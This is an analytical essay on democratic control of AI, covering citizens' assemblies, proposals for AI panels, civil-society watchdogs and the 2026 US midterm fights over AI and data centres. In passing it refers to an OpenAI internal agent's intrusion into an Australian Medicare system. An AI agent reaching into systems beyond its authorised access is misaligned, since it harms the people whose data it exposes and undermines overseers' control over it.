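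Members chosen by lot don't need campaign donations or re-election, so *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that random selection "shields against capture". That is true of the selection itself. But once the organizers have drawn 100 names, a lobbyist has only 100 people to persuade, and most of them will know less about AI than a legislator's staff.

### How an assembly works, and who could bias it

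*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes the usual two-stage draw. Organizers invite a large number of people at random, then choose members from those who volunteer, trying to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Volunteers may still be unusual in other ways. If one person in five is very worried about AI, and worried people are three times as likely as others to accept the invitation, they would make up 43% of the volunteers. Quotas for age and education might not correct this unless the organizers also asked about attitudes to AI. Some members then drop out around the first day, which can upset the balance again. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing the panel with likely dropouts in mind. Recruiters can also cheat. In 2018 Ireland's assembly had to replace seven members because a recruiter had found them through friends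 and family.

The authority that commissions an assembly normally chooses its question, and this may be the easiest place to bias the result without anyone lying. A health ministry that asks how hospitals should introduce AI has already decided that they should. Letting members change the question would help, as would letting a parliament or a public petition set it.

Organizers then brief the members, most of whom will not know how a frontier model works. They write background papers and invite experts for members to question. Whoever selects the experts can tilt the outcome, particularly because so many AI experts work for the companies or used to. The usual safeguards are an advisory group drawn from opposing camps and a right for members to call their own witnesses.

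Members then discuss the evidence in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps confident speakers from dominating. A facilitator can also steer the group, deliberately or not, by choosing which remarks to write down. Several current plans would give part of the facilitator's work to AI. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", for instance, helps large groups find statements they can all accept. This makes discussion cheaper, but a company could then supply the facilitator for a debate about itself. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed.

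At the end, members vote on the recommendations. They should be able to vote in secret and on each measure separately, since whoever drafts the text could otherwise attach an unpopular measure to a popular one. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 doesn't show that most of the public would agree after the same discussion. Requiring a larger majority reduces the risk of adopting a measure that most of the public would oppose, but it lets a minority block change.

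In the last step, the authority replies to the assembly's recommendations. Without a duty to answer, ministers can praise the assembly, adopt the recommendations they already liked and ignore the rest. When Ireland's parliament set up its 2016 assembly, it required the government to respond to each recommendation. Such a duty provides one part of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the power-holder must explain itself, but it does not provide a sanction.

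### What changes for a global assembly

There is no list of the world's population to draw names from. The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change, instead randomly selected 100 points on a map, with crowded areas more likely to be chosen, and local organizations recruited people near each one. This gives those organizations considerable influence over who takes part, and a government that can shut them down has even more.

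Translation affects the quality of discussion as well as the budget. Simultaneous interpreters normally work at least in pairs, so an assembly with 20 languages would need 40 or more of them for a single room, and more still if members split into small groups. Organizers could save money by grouping members by language, but then a farmer from Bihar would mostly hear from other Hindi speakers, which defeats much of the purpose of a transnational assembly.

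A representative global sample of 100 people would include about 25 who are offline. To join a video call, they would need a device, a connection and probably someone to help them, and the helper could influence what they say. Flying everyone to one city avoids this problem but excludes people who can't get a visa or leave their children. The French climate convention cost more than €5 million even though its members shared a language and could travel by train. A global assembly would also need funding, and the richest potential funders are the companies and governments it is meant to judge.

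### Dividing 100 seats by population

The world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026, according to UN projections, which makes one seat for every 83 million.

| Country | Population (approx.) | Exact share of 100 seats | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | 17.8 | 18 |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17.0 | 17 |
| United States | 349 million | 4.2 | 4 |
| Australia | 27 million | 0.3 | 0 |
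| Tuvalu | 9,500 | 0.0001 | 0 |

An assembly that met every year would seat someone from Tuvalu about once every 8,700 years. The 39 countries that the UN classes as small island developing states together have about 65 million people, too few for one seat. Around 150 of the UN's 193 members have populations too small to round up to a seat, so organizers would have to pool them into regions and draw lots.

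This is fair on the all-affected principle, because a Tuvaluan has the same chance of being chosen as an Indian. Governments are used to a different kind of equality, in which each state has one vote in the General Assembly. Tuvalu's government might reasonably ask why it should respect a body that will almost never include a Tuvaluan. Guaranteeing every country a seat would require at least 193 seats and would give each Tuvaluan far more weight than each Indian. One compromise allots seats in proportion to the square root of population. India would then have about twice as many seats as the United States instead of four times, though Tuvalu would still have a poor chance of a seat on a panel of 100.

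The big countries raise other problems. Americans would have four of the hundred votes on rules aimed largely at American companies, and a president who rejects "globalist" schemes would probably object. India and China would together have 35 seats, enough to block a decision that needs two-thirds. Members are not delegates and need not vote with their compatriots, but the 17 from China would return to a country whose government punishes dissent. A secret ballot would protect how they voted more than what they said in discussion.

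### Current proposals for AI

The proposals differ most in what happens after the panel gives its view. Austin says any of them must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She looks partly to the companies, which have said they favour democratic governance and could now act on that.

| Proposal | Who would convene it | What it would cover | Whether the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
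| Rose | Governments and companies | Public values and priorities | No; experts turn them into policy |
| Citizens' Track | Communities, linked to UN forums and AI summits | Local hopes and concerns about AI | No; the forums would "engage" with it |
| Landemore | AI companies at first, the UN for the final assembly | What AI is for, what it must never do and who governs it | Not in court; it would carry moral weight |
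| Frazier | The US government | Which constitutions qualify an AI model | Only for companies that want federal contracts |
| One Project | A new international body | Goals, prohibitions and the sharing of wealth | Yes, where governments enforce it |

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, makes the most modest proposal. He works for IBM and used to run public consultations at Meta. In his plan, the public sets values and priorities, experts handle technical matters, and national security stays out of public view. The line between setting priorities and handling technical matters is less clear than he suggests. A panel could demand that companies report serious incidents quickly, but a company's experts would then define "serious". OpenAI's September list of incidents left out the Medicare intrusion. Leaving security to experts would also deny the public a say over the military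 uses that Anthropic and the Department of Defense fought about.

The Citizens' Track starts with community assemblies, which need not follow national borders and so could include people such as asylum seekers. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes "docking points" where international meetings would hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes the aim as two-way dialogue, and the proposal was launched at a side event of the Global Dialogue in July. It has some official interest, since the Swiss foreign ministry was a partner in an early workshop, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Switzerland will also host the next AI summit, in 2027. But a docking point gives communities only as much influence as the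 meeting itself has, and the Global Dialogue has very little.

Landemore's plan, published in August 2026, aims to reach the most people. She is a political theorist at Yale who helped design citizens' assemblies in France and advised OpenAI on public input in 2023. She wants to begin with a consultation through the companies' own chatbots, because OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users and no government can reach so many people. AI models would summarize the answers by region and produce a draft within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

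She concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that AI summaries can obscure moral differences. She argues that the later stages should correct these problems, and that if time runs out the world will at least have a draft. However, the first version would probably shape everything after it, and it would come from the least representative stage. Neither OpenAI nor Google offers its chatbot in mainland China, and people without internet access could not take part.

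Landemore compares the finished document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She also expects those who refuse it to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That threat might sway a middle power, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

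*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council with a narrower remit but more power within it. The council would choose, but not write, three model constitutions, the documents in which developers set out the values and rules their models should follow. Its members, a representative group of 100 Americans, would serve for two years after three months of briefing. Companies, research organizations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidates, which CAISI, the government's testing body, would assess. A developer could ignore all three constitutions, but its model would then not qualify for federal contracts.

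This would limit the government as a customer, and no such limit existed in the Anthropic dispute. If all three constitutions ruled out autonomous killing, the Department of Defense could not buy a model without that restriction, unless the law exempted it. The proposal is weakest in its briefing process, because experts in government and industry would prepare the briefing materials, so the companies would help teach the people who choose among their constitutions. The council would also have no foreign members, and a constitution for models sold to the US government would not necessarily have covered OpenAI's internal agent.

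*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, is the only paper that gives assemblies the final word on substance. It proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Assemblies would set goals and prohibitions, a technical body would turn them into standards, and existing governments would enforce the standards through chip controls, laws, taxes and public shares in AI companies. China would not have to join, because democratic states control the supply of advanced chips. But those states include the United States, so the assembly's decisions would bind American companies only as long as the US government agreed. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizens' panels that help set AI rules, but those supporters may not want a panel to overrule Congress.

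An assembly could also be useful without giving orders. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that every side could trust during a slowdown (2026). They compare the AI race to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, and a trusted witness could raise its estimate. But if racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, trust no longer helps, and the witness would need penalties behind it, as an international institution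 would. Citizens drawn by lot also couldn't detect a secret training run themselves, so they would need evaluators with access.

Assemblies are probably best suited to a narrower role than most of these plans suggest. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* assigns them to judge what society values and how much risk it will accept for those things. They can take their time on such questions, which they could not do in a technical emergency. An assembly could have set a reporting deadline for AI intrusions years before June 2026, but it would not have helped Services Australia on the day the warning arrived.

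### Objections of principle

Nobody authorized the panel's members, who are chosen by lot, and voters cannot remove them as they can an elected representative. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). The members change their minds because they have studied evidence that the rest of the public has not, so a binding decision would require the public to defer to people who no longer think as it does.

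Supporters usually defend assemblies chosen by lot by comparing them to juries, which few people consider illegitimate although nobody elects their members. The comparison works because an elected legislature created the jury and wrote the law it applies. A parliament could authorize an AI assembly in the same way and keep the right to reject its advice. The city of Paris has already made its citizens' assembly permanent. No global parliament exists to do this, however, and Verhulst (2024) objects that there is no global public authority "with teeth" either, and prefers local, regional and European assemblies. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, still see value in a standing global body that educates millions of people. A standing global assembly is already forming, with climate as its first subject. Until states agree to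 create such a body by treaty, it has a much stronger claim to give advice than to make binding decisions.

The other objection is that a panel may lend legitimacy to decisions already made. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and tested a model trained on those principles. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. This was not dishonest, because the company had never promised to adopt the public's version. Even so, One Project, which wants the public to take control from the companies, credits the non-profit's assemblies with having shaped guidelines at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company can evidently gain democratic credit without giving up any of its freedom to decide.

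*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a way to check such claims by grading separately how much of the decision a democratic process makes and how good that process is. A well-run panel that a company may ignore scores well only on quality. To score well on both, a developer would have to convene the panel before it decides, let members reject the whole plan, and publish in advance which decisions it will hand over or what response it owes the panel. Members can do little if the developer breaks that promise, because the panel will have disbanded. Someone still following the issue has to make the breach public.

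## The case for independent watchdogs and organized public pressure

A newspaper, union or campaign group can pursue a broken promise for years after a citizens' panel has disbanded. People who trust such groups doubt that the powerful often give way to good arguments alone. They think companies and ministers change course when refusing would harm their interests. On this view, it is more important for the public to be able to organize, find out what is happening and impose consequences for bad conduct than to be consulted by people who may listen politely and do nothing.

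Advocates of independent watchdogs doubt that governments will restrain AI companies without outside pressure. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states have reasons to rely on powerful AI companies instead of restraining them, because a leading AI industry adds to national power. In *Civil Society*, Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) point out that many governments also lack their own experts and depend on the companies, or on consultants, at every stage of policymaking. They describe states and companies as players stuck in a game that ends badly for everyone, and want civil society, the associations independent of both, to join as another player.

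### Galbraith's countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave this idea its best-known name, "countervailing power", in his 1952 book *American Capitalism*. Economists of his time expected competition to restrain large companies, since rivals would take the customers of any company that charged too much. But a few giant firms dominated many American industries and avoided undercutting one another. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001), he argued that the restraint now came from the groups these firms bargained with, such as workers who formed unions and retail chains big enough to force suppliers' prices down.

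Galbraith thought that power usually produced opposing power, and steel was his clearest case. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour shift every two weeks. They needed work and could not easily move away, so they had a strong reason to organize, and the companies had profits they could win a share of.

He allowed for exceptions, and two matter for AI. First, people need some minimum capacity to organize, which steelworkers had because they met every day and the company needed their labour. People harmed by a frontier model may live in dozens of countries, never meet, and have nothing the developer needs. Second, a buyer has little power over a supplier when demand exceeds supply, because the supplier can sell to someone else. Businesses competing for scarce computing capacity therefore have little power to set conditions.

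Economists have disputed Galbraith's theory of countervailing power since the 1950s, and in 2001 he conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". According to Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008), it is unclear whether a big retailer passes its discounts on to shoppers, and in some later models its bargaining power can even raise consumer prices. Similarly, a hospital union bargaining over AI might win job guarantees for its members but leave patients with an unsafe diagnostic system.

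If opposing power does not arise by itself, the law can help people build it. The Forge, a magazine for organizers, gives two American examples. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected workers who formed unions, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 obliged banks to serve their local communities, which gave neighbourhood groups a legal duty to hold them to. In OnLabor's *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*, the law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs call for similar help for tenants, debtors and people on welfare. But Sachs and Andrias (2024) acknowledge in *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing* that a movement must already be powerful to get such a law passed.

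### Three conditions for challenging a company

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply this way of thinking to AI companies. They ask what outsiders need to challenge a company's decision and get a response. They don't reject citizens' panels, but they warn that seeking consensus can hide remaining objections. They set out three conditions for effective challenge: the capability to organize, separation of powers and independent information.

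Groups currently have few ways to challenge automated systems because most complaint procedures handle one person at a time. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system may be able to appeal her own case, but not contest the system that refused thousands of others. Cohen and Suzor would give groups a formal role in writing and enforcing rules and in overseeing companies, and would admit them by objective criteria instead of by invitation. They also discuss data cooperatives, which would bargain with developers over the use of their members' data and could withhold it.

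Separation of powers here means that many people and bodies, inside and outside a company, can each check the others. One example comes from the drug industry, where a chief executive may have to sign personally before a production manager can overrule quality control, so the executive can't later claim ignorance. In AI, safety staff, auditors, suppliers and large customers could do the checking, provided that the company cannot dismiss them at will and that they have no conflicting interests.

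OpenAI's history shows how hard this is. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back after investors objected and staff threatened to resign. Cohen and Suzor blame the structure in part, because the board could remove the chief executive without formally having to explain why, which made its decision look arbitrary. The episode also complicates the case for countervailing power, because employees and investors used organized pressure to defeat the body that was supposed to protect the public interest.

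Independent information may be the most important condition for public pressure, since people cannot organize against something they have never heard of. Cohen and Suzor suggest public databases where anyone can report an incident, published audits, and a right to request information from companies, as citizens in many countries can from their governments. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a conditional right to data from large online platforms.

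### How the tools work

Each of the usual tools threatens something different, and each needs someone in the right position to use it.

| Tool | Who must act | What the target stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Union bargaining | Workers who can stop work together | Labour, and with it output or services |
| Lawsuits | Someone with an injury that a court recognizes | Damages, permission to continue, and the secrecy of its documents |
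| Whistleblowing | An employee with inside knowledge | Secrecy, and then reputation or legal safety |
| Shareholder resolutions | Investors with enough votes | Investors' support and, for directors, their seats |
| Consumer boycotts | Customers who can go elsewhere | Revenue |
| Independent audits | An auditor with access, and a buyer or regulator who relies on the result | A sale, certificate or licence that depends on passing |
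| Investigative research | Journalists, academics and campaigners | Control over what the public knows |

Unions are the closest to Galbraith's original case, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* still uses his term. A strike hurts an employer immediately. City workers in Oakland, California, backed a strike by 94.1% in October 2026 and soon had a contract requiring the city to retrain or move people whose jobs AI threatens, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so arbitrators settle their disputes. In August the arbitrators refused a union's request for advance notice of AI that hospitals expected to use. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that they called the request too "onerous", partly because suppliers often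 guard their AI as intellectual property.

The Ontario ruling also points to a limit on what unions can do. They mostly bargain with employers who use AI, and a hospital may know little more about a supplier's model than its nurses do. The American teachers' union AFT (2026) has drafted contract language that includes a right to audit generative AI systems, but an employer can grant only the access it has. Engineers at the frontier developers have more leverage because their scarce skills make them hard to replace. Google's staff used that leverage in 2018 to oppose Maven, a military project. Reis finds signs that such resistance has weakened since, and engineers will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their work, as their employers intend.

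Lawsuits can force a company to pay and to hand over documents, but they work better for past injuries than for future dangers. A plaintiff normally has to identify a specific legal wrong and prove that the defendant caused it, and in some countries must also show a concrete injury. Few Australians could show a loss from the Medicare intrusion, since OpenAI's agent apparently reached no patient records. When a breach affects many people slightly, courts may insist on assessing each person's damages separately. Cohen and Suzor note that lawyers then have little reason to take the case.

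A whistleblower can reveal what no outsider would think to ask about, but she bears most of the consequences herself. Legal protection against dismissal helps, but it can't make another company hire her. Shareholders risk less, but their resolutions are often only advisory, and at several frontier AI companies the founders or leaders have special powers to defeat a vote by ordinary shareholders. Investors also care mainly about their investment. The Just Security article cites research on 52 listed American companies, which found that those with formal accountability for social risks had steadier share prices. That might persuade some investors, but the sample is small, and cautious companies may be more likely to have both formal accountability and steady share prices.

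A boycott works only if customers can switch to another supplier. Snyder describes studies of American drug and hospital markets in which large buyers won discounts only where suppliers competed. Several companies sell frontier models, so a national health service could make outside testing a condition of its contract. It could also use its buying power to press a company to remove safeguards, as the Department of Defense tried to do with Anthropic.

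To keep auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them, Cohen and Suzor propose a rule, borrowed from finance, that bars auditors from selling other services to the same client. They would also require companies to change auditors periodically and publish the reports. Journalists and academics can investigate without a company's consent, but online platforms have sometimes blocked their research.

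People who live near a proposed data centre have more leverage over the company building it than most others do. The company needs land, water, electricity and usually planning permission, so local people can delay the project. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from a human rights institute that studies business, recommends community benefit agreements, in which the company makes enforceable promises on matters such as local jobs and the environment. The institute concedes that these work only where a community has bargaining power. Residents can also lack the information they need to bargain, since technology companies successfully lobbied for EU rules that hide the energy and water use of individual data centres from the people living near them. And residents will naturally bargain over their own water supply before they consider how the models affect people abroad.

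The tools work better together. A whistleblower's document can start a newspaper investigation, which gives lawyers a case and legislators a reason to hold hearings. Australian campaigners used nearly all of these tools against "robodebt", an unlawful government scheme for recovering welfare payments.

### An independent layer of oversight

Pressure of this kind comes and goes with public attention. The *Just Security* article, published in March 2026, proposes a more permanent layer of oversight, independent of both companies and states and made up of oversight boards, watchdog groups, university labs and councils of users. Its author is a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board and uses it as a flawed but working model.

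The oversight bodies would make binding decisions on companies. They would choose their own members from open nominations around the world, and would include engineers, health specialists and people harmed by platforms as well as lawyers. They would have the mandate and money to warn of harm before it spreads, because case-by-case review is too slow for AI. Their funding would come from several sources, perhaps through an industry-wide fund, so that no company could disable them by withholding money. They would also publish whether companies had followed their decisions, using plain wording in several languages, and investors would receive the results.

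Little of this existed in AI by early December 2026. No frontier developer appears to have let an independent body overrule it on training or releasing a model. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but its wider recommendations are not binding. Companies that signed the White House Accord choose their own auditors, and the Accord does not require them to publish what they did about the auditors' findings. No industry-wide levy pays for oversight, and Meta alone funds its board. Work on anticipating harm is further along. METR and the UN's scientific panel both do some of it, but neither can require a company to act.

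The proposal is least clear about where the board would get the power to make binding decisions. A company can grant that power by contract, as Meta did, but it will hesitate to let outsiders stop its most valuable product. A parliament can grant it by law, but then the board depends on a state for its existence. Courts do too, yet judges can rule against the government that appointed them because it cannot easily dismiss them or cut their pay. An AI board would probably need similar protection, so in practice it would be independent of ministers but would still depend on the law.

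The proposal would also make this layer "answerable only to the public interest". This omits what Bovens calls the forum. The public interest cannot question a board or remove its members, and a board that picks its own successors could drift far from that interest before anyone could correct it.

### Who chose the watchdogs, and who pays them

Nobody elects a newspaper or a rights group, and its views may be unpopular. Defenders answer that it doesn't need a mandate because it cannot give orders. It brings facts or complaints to courts, legislators and customers, who decide for themselves. Elections also serve some people badly. Cohen and Suzor point out that a majority may not recognize a danger that falls mainly on a small group. Asylum seekers are one example. This is a good defense of campaigners and reporters, but it does not cover a board with binding powers, which would give orders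 and need someone's authority to do so. Unions can partly answer the objection because their members can usually vote out the leaders.

CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, received 293 responses to a survey it published in 2026 as *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. Only 17% of respondents said their organizations tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. Nearly half did no such work, and about a third said they would like to. The true share of active groups may be even lower, because organizations with no interest in AI had less reason to answer.

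Those who wanted to do more lacked both money and staff who understood the technology, and the lack of money made it harder to hire such staff. A Nigerian respondent wrote that the country had too few experts who could audit an AI system, so campaigners could not credibly challenge the organizations using one. Secrecy made the work harder. 45% of respondents complained that organizations did not reveal when and how they used AI, and 38% that developers did not explain how their systems worked. In Argentina, several groups asked the government about a new security unit with powers to monitor social media using AI, and got no reply.

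Funders can also influence what researchers study. Disha Verma, who studies AI policy in India, told CIVICUS that funders pay well for work on AI safety institutes or guardrails but lose interest when a researcher asks whether the police or welfare offices should use AI at all. Such preferences can keep the most critical projects from starting, even if funders censor no one.

Supporters reply that the remedy is more sources of funding. The European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* recommends long-term EU money and a share of the fees and fines that companies pay under the Digital Services Act. The fund's own position illustrates the problem, because it and one other philanthropic body together support more than 80 European organizations working on technology, and a change of priorities at either would affect many of them. Compulsory fees would help because a company cannot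 withhold them from a critic. Fines are less suitable because groups funded by them would gain whenever a regulator punished a company. Public money is risky where the government is a heavy user of AI, so a mixture seems safer than any single source.

The objection about geography is the hardest of these to answer. Groups in poorer countries told CIVICUS that travel costs, visa rules and the dominance of English kept them out of international meetings, and some could not afford the data to join online. An organization in Nigeria said that small groups "are left to adapt to systems we had no say in shaping". Watchdogs based in Brussels or San Francisco may therefore repeat the pattern they criticize in companies, where a few people in rich countries decide which harms deserve attention.

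The usual recommendation is to build alliances. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* calls for coalitions with more members from the Global South and more unions, artists and environmental movements, along with technical mentoring and guides in many languages. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro want groups in different countries to use common methods so that they can compare results and act together. Strong campaigns can also start outside rich countries. Brazilian groups, for example, opposed a light-touch bill that the industry favoured, though the stronger replacement was not yet law when CIVICUS reported.

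Alliances do less where criticism is dangerous. By CIVICUS's ratings, only 7.2% of the world's people live in countries where civic freedoms are reasonably well protected. A respondent working in Afghanistan said security concerns and official restrictions kept their organization from campaigning on AI at all. Groups abroad could take up such cases, but they would be speaking for people who could not safely contradict them.

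## Does public pressure change what governments and companies do?

Unions, reporters and campaign groups can check governments and companies only if the people they press give way. Pressure has influence when a decision changes after it and would probably not have changed without it. The second condition is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure. A company or minister who does what campaigners asked may have had other reasons or have planned the change all along, though campaigners tend to claim victory anyway. The best available evidence is that the decision-maker had already committed money or reputation to the opposite course, or that the decision went the other way in a similar place where nobody protested.

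Most of the evidence on AI comes from the United States, where AI became an election issue in 2026 and people in the industry spent heavily to influence the result.

### What people want

Americans favour rules for AI by wide margins. In September 2025, 80% of adults told Gallup that they wanted to keep government rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The 2026 Quinnipiac poll that found 86% support for independent safety standards used almost the same condition. Few respondents would notice slower development in their own lives. If the polls had mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead in AI, fewer people might have agreed.

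Austin reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, while 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist. Wording probably also explains why more people supported the more drastic step. The question combined two pauses, so someone who objected only to a nearby data centre could have said yes to both.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, provoke the firmest opposition. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their views in their own words, people mentioned environmental damage most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life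 at 15%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are also the ones who oppose data centres nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Even so, many opponents would object to any large building that used as much water and power.

Many people seem unwilling to accept money in return for a data centre near their home. In an October poll of 2,500 registered voters, a majority said they would refuse a one-time payment of any size, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Refusing a hypothetical payment is easier than refusing a real one, but when a developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, proposed paying residents $10,000 each, they compared it to a bribe.

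Polls show what people want more clearly than how much they care. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll in November, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But asking people about a specific issue encourages them to say it matters. In a Marquette poll before the election, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A politician can therefore ignore majority opinion on AI if the same voters care more about petrol prices.

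Opinion in other countries was milder than in the United States, at least before the incidents of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. In the United States, half were more concerned. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States, whose government has the most direct power over the leading developers.

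### Money and votes in the midterms

Two rival networks of political funds, both built around super PACs, tried to shape the new Congress. Super PACs are American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The information on the main funders comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which used federal filings.

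| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Main funders | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half of the first $80 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
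| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are little evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, presumably so that they would listen to the group later. A frontier developer provided much of the money for stricter rules, and the president of its main competitor provided much of the money against them, so this was not a simple contest between the public and the industry.

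Bores wrote New York's law on frontier models, and the industry's network wanted to show other legislators that writing such a law could hurt them politically. He lost his primary for a seat in the House of Representatives in June even though his supporters' network outspent the other side by almost two to one, so money cannot fully explain his defeat. The defeat also had limited success as a warning, since Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written state AI laws, both won House seats in November.

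The defeat also backfired on one of the people who had paid for it. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he backed out after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. This is one of the clearest cases of influence in the campaign, because the employees protested against that specific plan and his company needs their work. But he may have backed out because the network had become an embarrassment to its donors in general. Ron Conway, an investor and its only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

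Both networks mostly stayed out of competitive races in the autumn. The Intercept's analysis of federal filings found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races (reported in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The Intercept attributed the retreat to the public's mood. Leading the Future also had a tactical reason, because it thought money went further in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The exception was the $4.8 million that two AI-linked committees spent in a late attempt to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

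Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of their candidates had attacked data centres or the technology industry, but this does not show that AI won them the election. Voters were also unhappy about prices, corruption and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes Democratic victories in states the party had not expected to win to national political conditions.

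The August survey offers somewhat better evidence. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. But the survey cannot rule out that some people decided to vote against Trump first and then turned against the data centres he promotes. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) covers an analysis by a group called Humans First, which would be persuasive only if similar counties without projects had swung less. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found the effect in rural counties mixed.

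Local ballot measures are more informative because voters answered a single question. The Free Press Journal cites a count of 41 measures to restrict data centres across ten states, of which voters rejected only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Humans First counted 46 wins out of 47. The measures ranged from permanent bans to advisory votes, so some of the wins may not be binding.

In one contest, however, the candidate who asked less of a developer won. In McCracken County, Kentucky, the independent candidate for the county's top office supported a large data centre but wanted the developer to sign an agreement on local benefits. The incumbent, who had simply welcomed the project, won by more than 12,000 votes to about 7,600, according to Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*.

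### State laws

The strongest rules on frontier AI models in the United States are state laws, and California's experience shows how much a demand can be weakened before it becomes law. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut a model down. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Developers and investors lobbied against it, and Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

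Something similar happened in New York with a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

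Campaigners for regulation can claim some influence here, because neither state would probably have acted without public concern about AI. But the companies can claim at least as much, since both governors removed the parts that could have stopped a release. Legislators also had their own reasons to act, including that Congress had not.

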